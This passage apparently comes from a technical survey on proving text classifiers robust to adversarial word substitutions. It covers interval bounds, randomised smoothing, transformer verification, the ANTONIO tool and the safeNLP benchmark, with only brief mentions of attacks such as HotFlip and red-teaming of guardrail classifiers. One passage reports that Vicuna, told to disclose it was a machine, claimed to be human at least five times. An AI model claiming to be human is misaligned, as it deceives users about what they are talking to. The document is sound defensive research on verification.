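Attackers also gained more than defenders from extra computation, since doubling it for both the attack and the adversarial training raised the attack's success rate at every model size tested. This advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it with adversarial training.

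## Proving a classifier right throughout a region

When an attack fails, a longer search or a different attack might still succeed. A verifier can rule that out for a stated region by proving that no point in it gets a wrong label. Such proofs are easy for a network with a handful of units but become much harder as networks grow, so much of the research on text has tried to make them easier to find.

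### The task

Suppose a classifier gives each label c a score s<sub>c</sub>(x) for the input vector x. The margin of the correct label y is its lead over the best of the others:

margin(x) = s<sub>y</sub>(x) − max<sub>c ≠ y</sub> s<sub>c</sub>(x)

The classifier is right at x when the margin is positive. A certificate for a region R is a proof that the smallest margin in R is positive.

PGD gives an upper bound on this minimum, because the margin at any point it finds is at least as large as the smallest one. A verifier instead calculates a lower bound, and if that bound is positive, the proof is complete. If it is negative, either some point in the region gets a wrong label or the bound is too low. An incomplete verifier then returns "unknown". A complete one continues searching until it finds a proof or a counterexample, though it may run out of time first.

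### Bounding a small network

Take a region in which x<sub>1</sub> lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and x<sub>2</sub> between −0.1 and 0.3, and a network whose margin is

margin = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + 0.3

ReLU is a common building block of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

#### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn. Here x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. The difference x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> lies between −0.1 and 0.7, which ReLU turns into 0 to 0.7. The lowest margin consistent with these intervals is

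0.1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.3

This proves nothing. The calculation combines the lowest sum, which needs x<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, with the highest difference, which needs x<sub>1</sub> = 0.6. No input has both values, but IBP keeps only the two intervals and does not record that both depend on x<sub>1</sub>.

#### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each quantity with a formula in the inputs. The first ReLU always receives a positive number, so it can be dropped. The second receives a number z between −0.1 and 0.7, and over that range ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−0.1, 0) to (0.7, 0.7), which is 0.875z + 0.0875. Substituting the line for the second ReLU gives

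margin ≥ (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − 0.875(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) − 0.0875 + 0.3 = 0.125x<sub>1</sub> + 1.875x<sub>2</sub> + 0.2125

The right-hand side is smallest at x<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and x<sub>2</sub> = −0.1, where it equals 0.05. This is already a proof, and it takes little more work than the interval calculation.

#### Splitting into cases

Splitting the region by the sign of x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> gives the exact minimum. Where the difference is positive or zero, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, x<sub>1</sub> cancels, and the margin is 2x<sub>2</sub> + 0.3, which is at least 0.1. Where it is negative, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + 0.3, which is at least 0.4. The exact minimum is therefore 0.1.

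Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes a quick bound on the whole region, splits the region only if that bound is inconclusive, and repeats the process on each part. If the constant in the example were 0.22 instead of 0.3, linear relaxation would give a lower bound of −0.03, and the verifier would have to split the region to find the true minimum of 0.02. If the constant were 0.15, the search would end with a counterexample at x<sub>2</sub> = −0.1, where the margin would be −0.05.

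SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers reach the same answers through logic. They treat each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases and look for an input that satisfies one case for every ReLU and makes the margin zero or negative. If no such input exists, the property holds. Both methods are complete for ReLU networks, but each ReLU whose input can take either sign may double the number of cases. 30 such ReLUs could produce over a billion cases.

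The strongest current verifiers combine quickly computed bounds with splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, running them on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to tighten them, splits the problem when the tightened bounds still fail, and runs many of these calculations at once on a graphics processor.

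Even a correct proof can involve an idealisation, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds numbers as it runs the network. Ladner and colleagues had to adopt a special rule for counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding decides the label. Rounding hardly matters for a text with a comfortable margin.

### Covering every listed substitution

To use these methods on text, a verifier needs a region that contains every input the attacker might produce. Jia and colleagues assumed an attacker who may replace any or all of the words in a text. Each word has its own list of up to eight allowed substitutes, which are its neighbours in embeddings designed to keep antonyms apart.

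For each word, they drew the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and its substitutes. In the earlier example, with "charming" at (0, 0), "delightful" at (2, 0) and "quaint" at (0, 1), the box runs from 0 to 2 in the first dimension and from 0 to 1 in the second. A review of 200 words gives 200 boxes, and IBP passes them all through the network together.

Every text this attacker can write lies inside the boxes, so a certificate for the boxes covers all these texts. The boxes also contain vectors such as (2, 1), which match no word. A proof can fail because of these vectors alone, so a failed proof doesn't show that an attack exists.

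A simpler defence would be to give all neighbouring words the same vector. But because neighbours have neighbours of their own, Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

#### Training on the bound

IBP gives very loose bounds for a network trained in the ordinary way. But the bound is itself a formula in the network's weights, so training can improve it. Jia and colleagues minimised

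(1 − κ) · loss on the original text + κ · upper bound on the loss over the boxes

where κ sets the balance between the two. Unlike the loss that adversarial training finds by searching, this bound is never too low, though it may be much too high. They began with boxes shrunk to a point and enlarged them gradually, because starting at full size cost 5 points of certified accuracy.

They also trained a layer that moves the word vectors so that a word and its substitutes fit into a smaller box. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews in their development set.

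The table shows results for long movie reviews and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the network labels correctly and for which IBP finds a proof.

| Network and task | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, reviews | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional network, reviews | Augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
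| Convolutional network, reviews | On the bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, reviews | Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, reviews | Augmentation | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, reviews | On the bound | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Small attention network, sentence pairs | Ordinary | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| Small attention network, sentence pairs | Augmentation | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| Small attention network, sentence pairs | On the bound | 73.7% | 72.4% |

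For the convolutional network trained on the bound, the true worst-case accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. After augmentation it could be from 0.3% to 35.2%, so the low certified figure reflects the looseness of the IBP bound more than the effect of augmentation. On the sentence pairs, augmentation came within 3 points of certified training in accuracy under attack, probably because the attacker may change only one short sentence, and random copies cover a larger share of its possible versions.

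Certified training also changed the kind of mistake that remained. The genetic attack either fooled the convolutional network by changing a couple of words or failed, whereas it could often fool the other networks by changing many. Most of the convolutional network's remaining mistakes were on reviews it had been unsure about before the attack.

Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the genetic attack on them took over 3 hours. Training the convolutional network for certification lowered its accuracy on ordinary text from 89% to 81%. It scored only 86% even on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. These are 2019 results for small networks, and BERT classifiers get well over 90% of the same reviews right.

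### Limiting the number of changes

Many attackers would change only a few words or letters, because a text with every word replaced looks odd. Huang and colleagues, also in 2019, certified networks against up to δ changes. A box around all the allowed texts would cover more than necessary, since one corner of it has every word changed at once.

Their region starts from the vector x<sub>0</sub> of the whole text and the vectors p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on of every version with a single change. It stretches each change by a factor of δ,

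corner<sub>m</sub> = x<sub>0</sub> + δ · (p<sub>m</sub> − x<sub>0</sub>)

and takes all the weighted averages of these corners and x<sub>0</sub>. To see why this covers the attacker, suppose δ is 2 and the attacker makes changes 1 and 2 in different places. The average of the two corners is

x<sub>0</sub> + (p<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>0</sub>) + (p<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>0</sub>)

which is exactly the vector of the text with both changes. The number of corners grows only with the number of single changes, not with the number of combinations. The verifier passes every corner through the first layer, records the lowest and highest value of each unit, and uses IBP from there.

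Huang and colleagues also tested every allowed version of each text, up to 1,436,026 for one sentence. This brute-force certificate gives the true worst-case accuracy. Each group of three figures below gives clean accuracy, accuracy under HotFlip, and accuracy over all versions.

| Texts and changes | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Adversarial training | Training on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
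| Short reviews, 3 typos | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3% | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7% | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8% | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1% |
| Short reviews, 3 synonyms | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8% | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6% | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6% | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5% |
| News, 2 typos | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1% | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0% | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6% | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1% |

The first row shows that accuracy under attack can overstate a network's robustness. The network trained adversarially with HotFlip kept 74.9% accuracy against HotFlip, slightly more than the certified network, but it classified every version correctly for only 25.8% of sentences. For example, HotFlip missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned the label from negative to positive. With synonyms, where a sentence has at most 5,136 versions, HotFlip missed much less, and adversarial training came within 2 points of certified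 training.

IBP could verify few of these networks when they weren't trained on the bound, partly because some synonyms have distant vectors, which makes the region large. When Huang and colleagues switched to embeddings that place synonyms close together, IBP verified up to 33.2% more examples.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

All these networks have only a few layers. IBP has trouble with more because its intervals can become much wider than the true ranges as layers are added. Take the two inputs of the worked example, each with an interval of width 0.4. One layer computes their sum a and their difference b, and the next computes (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, which equal x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>. IBP gives a and b intervals of width 0.8. It then gives x<sub>1</sub> the range from 0 to 0.8, although x<sub>1</sub> never leaves 0.2 to 0.6. Each such pair of layers doubles the width, so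 after ten pairs the interval would be 1,024 times too wide.

Linear relaxation would give exact bounds for this example because the terms would cancel. But it loses some precision at every ReLU or other nonlinear function, and later layers can magnify that loss. The length of the text matters as well as the depth of the network. Jia and colleagues suggest that their LSTM did worse than the convolutional network because an LSTM passes its bounds from word to word.

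BERT's standard version has 12 layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable certificate for BERT, and attributes this to the intervals growing exponentially with depth.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the method behind SAFER and RanMASK, avoids the problem by using only the network's outputs. It returns the label that wins a vote over many randomly edited copies of a text. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, and the network can be of any size.

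Suppose the procedure deletes each word with probability p, and on the original text a share μ of the votes goes to the correct label. An attacker replaces k words. With probability p<sup>k</sup>, the random deletions remove all k of those positions, and the two texts leave exactly the same words behind. The attack can therefore change the vote only in the remaining cases, so

share of correct votes on the attacked text ≥ μ − (1 − p<sup>k</sup>)

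If the result is above one half, the label can't change, whatever the new words are. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the bound guarantees at least 54% of the votes after five replacements but only 48% after six. Even with a unanimous vote, it covers at most six replacements at this p. With p = 0.5, it doesn't cover even one replacement, which is why these methods delete so much of the text.

There are too many possible deletions to count every vote, so the procedure samples a few thousand and uses a cautious estimate of μ. The certificate then holds with a stated confidence, usually 95%.

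#### AdaptDel

A long text can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be recognisable, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with length. For long movie reviews, it sets the rate so that about 23 words remain, with a minimum rate of 90%. A 460-word review then loses 95% of its words, and a unanimous vote could cover 13 replacements instead of six. A second version, AdaptDel+, uses training texts to tune the number of remaining words for each range of lengths.

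Their certificates cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements. The radius is the number of these edits that can't change the label. The table compares both versions with CERT-ED, which always deletes 90% of the words. All three use RoBERTa. Each pair gives clean accuracy followed by the average radius, which counts misclassified texts as zero.

| Task | RoBERTa alone | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
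|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| Long movie reviews | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

The method suits spam, where the few words that survive are usually enough to identify it. Distinguishing a three-star review from a four-star one takes more of the text, and on that task the vote loses over 10 points of accuracy and certifies less than one edit on average.

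A radius of about three words is also small for movie reviews that average 231 words. BERT-ATTACK changed 4.4% of the words in such reviews, or about ten. But the three edits can be anything, including the insertion of "not". This is useful against spam, but it may be a fault in a short review, where adding a negation can change the right label. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a proxy for a change in meaning.

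AdaptDel's larger certificates did not bring better results than CERT-ED's against actual attacks. On 200 long movie reviews, AdaptDel kept 57.5% accuracy under BERT-ATTACK and 48.5% under TextFooler, while CERT-ED kept 58.0% and 53.0%. FreeLB kept 6.0% and 10.0%. Some of the advantage over FreeLB may only reflect random votes disrupting an attack's search. The tests also stopped each attack after 3,000 queries or two hours and counted attacks that ran out of time as failures.

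#### CluCERT

Because smoothing needs only a network's answers, it can also be applied to a commercial language model. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried it on ChatGPT-3.5 in *CluCERT*. Their method first shortens the text by asking a language model which words matter most. It then makes 1,000 copies, masking some words in each and filling the gaps with synonyms. Finally, it groups the copies by meaning and counts only the votes from the largest group.

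Their bound resembles the one for deletions. If a copy keeps s of the n words and the attacker changes d of them, the chance that the copy keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. They also multiply Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 for how stable the answer is when synonyms fill the gaps. The average radius was 1.58 words on short movie reviews, 3.51 on news items and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. RanMASK, which leaves the gaps unfilled, reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

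These radii are better read as estimates of stability, because they are not proofs in the same sense as AdaptDel's. The argument requires two copies to be identical whenever the attacker's changes fall on masked words, but the synonym chosen for a masked word depends on that word, so changing the word can change the copy. The bound also applies to the vote over all copies, while the method counts only the largest group. The claim that grouping enlarges the radius assumes that grouping moves votes towards the correct label. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, and an edit to the full text could change which words are kept.

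### Proofs about whole transformers

Smoothing certifies a vote and requires thousands of classifications per text. To prove something about a single run of a transformer, the type of network that includes BERT and GPT, a verifier has to bound the outputs of its attention layers. For each word, an attention head multiplies a query vector with a key vector for every word in the text. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. When the input varies, the query and the keys vary together, so the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers.

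Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that these products, not the softmax, make a head hard to verify. If the query and a key can both vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for two words, so a fast method that works in all cases is unlikely to exist. If the attacker instead chooses from a list of substitutes for each word, the exact worst case is easy to compute.

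The reason is that the problem separates into single words. Fix the word that supplies the query, and ask whether the head's output, measured along some direction, can reach a value λ. It can only if some choice of substitutes makes

Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>score<sub>j</sub></sup> · (value<sub>j</sub> − λ) ≥ 0

Each term depends on one word, so the verifier picks the substitute that makes each term largest, adds the terms, and adjusts λ until the sum is zero. It repeats this for each candidate for the query word. The earlier 20-word review, with five options per word, has about 95 trillion versions, but the calculation needs only 475 scores for pairs of candidates, plus those for the query word itself. Enclosing a list of words in a box, as IBP does, can thus turn an easy problem into a hard one. The result covers only one head, while a transformer passes the outputs of many heads through further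 layers.

Ataei also partly explains why existing verifiers' bounds are loose. A verifier that bounds one operation at a time adds up the worst cases of all the operations, even though different inputs may cause them. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, a method that bounds the operations together gave tighter bounds than CROWN, a standard form of linear relaxation, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

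For whole networks, verifiers still relax each product separately, but they can choose the relaxation better. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) starts from two upper bounds on a product. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and at most k. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09 and the bounds are 0.9 and 0.1. An earlier verifier always used the first bound, q. Taking the smaller of the two would be best, but the result is not linear, and the number of cases would multiply from layer to layer.

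Their method, BuFFeT, uses a weighted average of the two bounds,

qk ≤ (1 − α) · first bound + α · second bound

which is linear and valid for any α from 0 to 1. One version sets each α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. The other adjusts all of them by gradient steps, much as in training, until the lower bound on the margin becomes positive or time runs out. Both are incomplete, so they can fail on a region where the classifier is in fact right.

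Liu and colleagues tested transformers with one to six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT, on two collections of reviews. For each of 1,400 tasks, they searched for the largest distance a word's vector could move without changing the label. The new method barely improved on the earlier verifier with one layer, but its optimised version certified distances up to 3.6 times as large with six layers and up to about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. The larger gains in deeper models fit the explanation above, that a tighter bound in an early layer helps every layer after it.

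| Network, on short movie reviews | Earlier verifier | BuFFeT, simple rule | BuFFeT, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

These average times are practical for checking a sample of texts, though 16 minutes per task is long for a six-layer network. The proofs are also narrower in one respect than Jia and colleagues' 2019 proofs, because they let only one word's vector move at a time rather than letting every word change at once. The standard six-layer networks also omit the division by the spread of the values from the usual normalisation step, which makes them easier to bound.

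The region is a ball around the word's vector, and it may not contain a synonym or any other word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their verifier with boxes drawn around the embeddings of meaningful text.

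## Building regions around sentences: ANTONIO and the safeNLP benchmark

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, built regions that contain real text by construction. They altered a sentence in several ways, turned every version into a vector and drew a region around the vectors. Their program ANTONIO does this for a whole dataset and lets users choose the alterations, encoders, training methods and verifiers.

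They also worked with whole sentences rather than single words. A fixed encoder turns each sentence into one embedding, and a small network labels the embedding. The verifier analyzes only the small network, so the encoder's size doesn't affect verification.

### Questions that a chatbot should recognise

Most earlier work on verifying text classifiers used film reviews, where a wrong label does little harm. Casadio and colleagues chose two tasks where an error could do more harm.

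The first dataset, R-U-A-Robot, contains 6,800 English sentences for training a classifier to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Some recent laws require a chatbot to answer that question truthfully. The positive examples include indirect wordings such as "I'm a man, what about you?". Casadio and colleagues labelled 680 ambiguous sentences as positive, along with the 2,720 clear ones, because they preferred an unnecessary disclosure to a missed one. This gave each label 3,400 sentences.

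The second dataset has 2,917 questions from Reddit, of which 1,417 are medical. A chatbot that recognises a medical question can decline to give advice. The robot questions mostly ask one thing in many wordings, while the medical questions cover many subjects and are often fragments, like "peritonsillar abscess drainage aftercare.. please help".

In both cases the classifier would filter messages before they reach a language model. When it labels a message positive, a simple program with fixed replies answers instead. Missing a positive message is worse than a false alarm, so Casadio and colleagues drew regions only around positive sentences. A certificate then means that the filter catches every message whose embedding lies in the region.

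They first checked whether a language model could do the job by itself. They told Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, to give a fixed reply whenever someone asked what it was. Excluding empty replies, Vicuna gave the fixed reply to 58% of the test questions that called for it, and it claimed to be human at least five times. A network with 128 hidden units, working on sentence embeddings, recognized 91% of such questions. Newer chatbots would probably do better, but a verifier could not prove anything about models that large.

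### From a sentence to a box

The procedure has five steps:

1. Make altered copies of a sentence. The rules of Moradi and Samwald change letters, delete, repeat or reorder words, and change the form of verbs. A language model can supply rewordings.
2. Turn the original and its copies into vectors with Sentence-BERT, an encoder whose training gives similar sentences similar embeddings. The small network takes vectors of 30 numbers.
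3. Rotate the vectors so that the directions in which they vary most line up with the axes.
4. Record the lowest and highest value in each dimension.
5. Ask a verifier whether the network gives the positive label everywhere between those limits.

From "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", six rules for changing words produce versions such as "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?" and "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?". With the original, that makes seven vectors. If v<sub>0</sub> is the vector of the original and v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>b</sub> are those of the copies, the semantic region is the set of all points x for which

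min<sub>k</sub> v<sub>kj</sub> ≤ x<sub>j</sub> ≤ max<sub>k</sub> v<sub>kj</sub>, in every dimension j

Building an epsilon-cube requires only the original sentence. Each x<sub>j</sub> can differ from v<sub>0j</sub> by up to ε, whether or not any rewording moves the embedding in that direction.

Rotation matters because sentence vectors rarely line up with the axes. Take four points in two dimensions, at (0, 0), (2, 2), (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). They lie close to a diagonal line, so the smallest upright box around them is a square with an area of 4. A box rotated 45 degrees can be about 2.83 long and 0.28 wide, with an area of 0.8. ANTONIO finds the rotation with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors. It rotates the vectors and keeps the box upright, so any verifier can use the result.

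The convex hull would fit even more closely. Casadio and colleagues rejected it because computing the hull of p points in m dimensions takes time that grows as p<sup>m/2</sup>. That formula probably overstates the difficulty for a handful of versions of one sentence, because a verifier could take the weights for mixing those versions as its inputs, much as ASCC searches over such weights in training. A more practical obstacle was that verifiers were designed for boxes, and the competition's older file format could not express the requirement that the weights add up to 1.

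### What the percentages measure

Let R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>n</sub> be the regions, and let V be the embeddings of a set of perturbed sentences. Three percentages describe the regions:

verifiability = 100 × (number of regions with a certificate) / n

coverage = 100 × (number of vectors in V that lie in at least one region) / (number of vectors in V)

embedding error = 100 × (number of regions that contain the embedding of a sentence of another class) / n

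If a verifier finds proofs for 150 of 200 regions, verifiability is 75%. If 400 of 1,000 perturbed sentences fall inside a region, coverage is 40%. If two of the 200 regions also contain a sentence with the other label, embedding error is 1%.

The embedding gap has no percentage of its own. If E is the encoder, a region R stands for the sentences

{ s : E(s) is in R }

and nobody can list them, because the encoder doesn't run backwards. Almost all the vectors in R match no sentence, and some sentences with another meaning may land in R. Coverage gives an estimate of how much relevant text the regions contain. Embedding error, which was at most 0.09% in the tests of Casadio and colleagues, measures how often the wrong text gets in.

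### Provable regions and useful regions

Small regions are easy to verify but contain little text. Casadio and colleagues showed how severe this trade-off is using a network that had only ordinary training and labelled 93.6% of the robot test set correctly. They used ERAN, an incomplete verifier that relies on linear relaxation, and Marabou, a complete verifier based on SMT. To measure coverage, they made 144,500 perturbed sentences by changing letters and words in the positive examples.

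| Regions for the robot questions | Average volume | Verifiability, ERAN | Verifiability, Marabou | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box around all positive sentences | 8 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 0% | not tested | 50.91% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10<sup>−30</sup> | 0% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Boxes around word-level changes | 1.3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10<sup>−60</sup> | 88.67% | not tested | 1.95% |

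Most of the small cubes can be verified, but they are nearly useless because they contain so few perturbed sentences. All 3,400 of them together contain only 2,821. The gap is wider on the medical data, where ERAN verified 97.86% of the small cubes, but all 989 together contained only ten of the 11,209 perturbed sentences.

Making ε ten times larger multiplies the volume of a cube by 10<sup>30</sup>, because the cube grows in all 30 dimensions. Most of the added space does not correspond to rewordings of the sentence, but the network must still give the right label there.

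The single large box is the opposite extreme. For each negative sentence inside it, Casadio and colleagues moved one side of the box just far enough to exclude that sentence, choosing the side that would exclude the fewest positive ones. The trimmed box still covers half the perturbed sentences, but the verifier found no proof for it. Dividing the positive sentences into 250 clusters and drawing a box around each raised verifiability only to 0.41%.

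Boxes drawn around altered sentences do better on both measures than cubes of similar average volume. The contrast is clearer in the medical data, where Casadio and colleagues reworded sentences with Polyjuice, the language model for making small edits. Those boxes had 200 times the average volume of the larger cubes and almost the same coverage (28.74% against 28.49%). Yet ERAN verified 50.09% of the boxes and 5.00% of the cubes, while Marabou verified 61.57% and 37.96%.

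The region's shape therefore seems to matter as well as its size. But average volume is a crude way to compare sizes, because a few very large boxes can dominate the average of thousands. The typical box may be much smaller than a cube, which would also make it easier to verify.

The coverage figures need more caution. The test sentences came partly from the same word-changing rules as the boxes, and some rules, such as changing a verb to the past tense, tend to give the same result each time. When they do, the test sentence lies in its box by construction. The table's coverage figures also count every region, certified or not. Since ERAN verified only 1.80% of the word-based boxes, most of their 47.67% coverage probably comes from boxes it did not verify.

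In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only the perturbed sentences that fell inside verified boxes. They had drawn the boxes around letter changes, word changes and Vicuna's rewordings together. With ordinary training, Marabou verified 2.56% of the boxes for the robot data, and these contained 2.85% of the perturbed sentences. On the medical data, it verified 58.71% of the boxes, which contained 58.82% of the sentences. The percentages are probably close because the test sentences appear to be the same ones used to define the boxes. If so, each sentence lies in its own box, and the share of sentences covered mostly repeats the share of boxes verified. Attacked sentences that weren't used to define the boxes would be a much better test.

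### How much depends on the verifier

Casadio and colleagues also ran several verifiers on their best medical case, which paired the Polyjuice boxes with a network trained adversarially on those boxes.

| Verifier | Shape of region | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Rotated box | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Rotated box | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Rotated box | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73% |
| CORA | Rotated box | 29.10% |

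Every row uses the same network and sentences. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are correct, the network classifies every point correctly in at least 88.41% of the boxes, so ERAN failed to verify more than a third of the provable ones. Marabou and α,β-CROWN are both complete, so the gap between them probably comes from boxes that Marabou did not finish.

A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of line segments. In two dimensions it can be a parallelogram or a hexagon, so it can follow a slanted group of points more closely than a box can. Using zonotopes nearly doubled the verifiability that CORA achieved, but Marabou and α,β-CROWN did not accept them as input, so the benefit of combining zonotopes with those two verifiers is unknown.

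The network in these tests has only 4,226 parameters, while the smallest encoder that Casadio and colleagues used has 22 million. Leaving the encoder out of the proof does not matter for a message that has already arrived, since a program can compute the message's embedding and check whether it lies in a verified box. But the program could just as easily run the network to get the label. Certificates are useful for messages that no one has sent yet, and how useful they are depends on how many of those messages will land in the boxes.

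### safeNLP in the verification competition

Casadio and colleagues used ANTONIO to make safeNLP, which in 2024 became the first text benchmark in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. The benchmark has two networks, one for robot questions and one for medical questions. Each has 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLU units and two outputs. Both networks were trained before the competition with PGD on boxes around altered sentences.

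The benchmark contains 1,080 specifications, chosen at random from the boxes for the two datasets. Each specification gives the lower and upper limits of every input and defines a counterexample as a point in the box that the network labels negative. If a verifier returns "unsat", it has found that no such point exists, and the box is certified. If it returns "sat", it must supply the point. The time limit is 20 seconds per specification, or six hours in total, which is the usual maximum for a benchmark.

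*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. All the tools in the 2026 competition entered safeNLP. Its specifications made up almost a third of the 3,373 problems in the main part of that competition, but they had much less influence on the ranking because each of the 24 benchmarks carried the same weight.

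The table gives 2026 results for all 3,373 problems, not for safeNLP alone. The last column includes problems that a tool did not attempt.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong, or no valid counterexample | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |
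| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | 2,812 |

α,β-CROWN settled at least 871 of safeNLP's 1,080 problems, even if all the problems it failed to settle were from safeNLP. The true number is probably higher, because safeNLP's networks are among the smallest in the competition. Many of the answers were probably refutations. When Casadio and colleagues ran Marabou on the same kind of boxes, with networks trained in the same way, it verified about 71% of the medical boxes but only 16% of the robot ones.

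SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Some of the missing proofs come from benchmarks where it solved no problems. Still, the difference suggests that gradient search finds most of the counterexamples in this competition, while many proofs need more elaborate methods.

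SobolBox samples many points, adjusts the most dangerous ones to try to break the specification, and answers "unsat" if none does. This doesn't prove that the answer is right, but the competition awards points for correct answers without requiring proofs, so a correct guess scores as much as a certificate. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a long-term goal. Vibecheck, which came second, is another reason to want such proofs. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and although none of its answers was wrong, it could still contain errors that didn't show up on these problems.

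### When a counterexample counts

Verifiers sometimes contradict each other. Under the rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the tool that answers "sat" must then prove it with a counterexample. The organisers run the network on the counterexample, and if the network gives the wrong label, the tools that answered "unsat" lose points.

Rounding complicates this check. Suppose a box allows an input to reach 0.30 and a tool submits a counterexample at 0.30005. Earlier competitions accepted small violations like this, which in effect enlarged the box. If the network is right everywhere in the original box but wrong just outside it, one tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and both would be correct under the rules.

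In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the point to lie exactly within the limits. They ran the network on it with fixed versions of the software, on an ordinary processor, and sorted the results as follows:

| Point inside the box | Output of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | Breaks the specification exactly | Full points, and "unsat" answers count as wrong |
| Exactly | Misses by no more than 0.0001 | Full points, but "unsat" answers are not penalised |
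| Exactly | Misses by more than 0.0001 | Counterexample rejected |
| Slightly outside | Any | Counterexample rejected |

The second row applies if, for example, a counterexample must give the negative label at least as high a score as the positive one but falls short by 0.00003 in the organisers' run. The tool may have found a genuine counterexample that disappears when a different computer adds the same numbers in a different order.

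The organisers' own run also involves rounding, so the rule makes the result repeatable but not exact. For safeNLP, even an exact counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

### Regions of harmful text

In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues applied ANTONIO's rotated boxes to guardrail classifiers, which screen what users send to a language model and what it sends back. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Developers usually test such classifiers by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful text past them.

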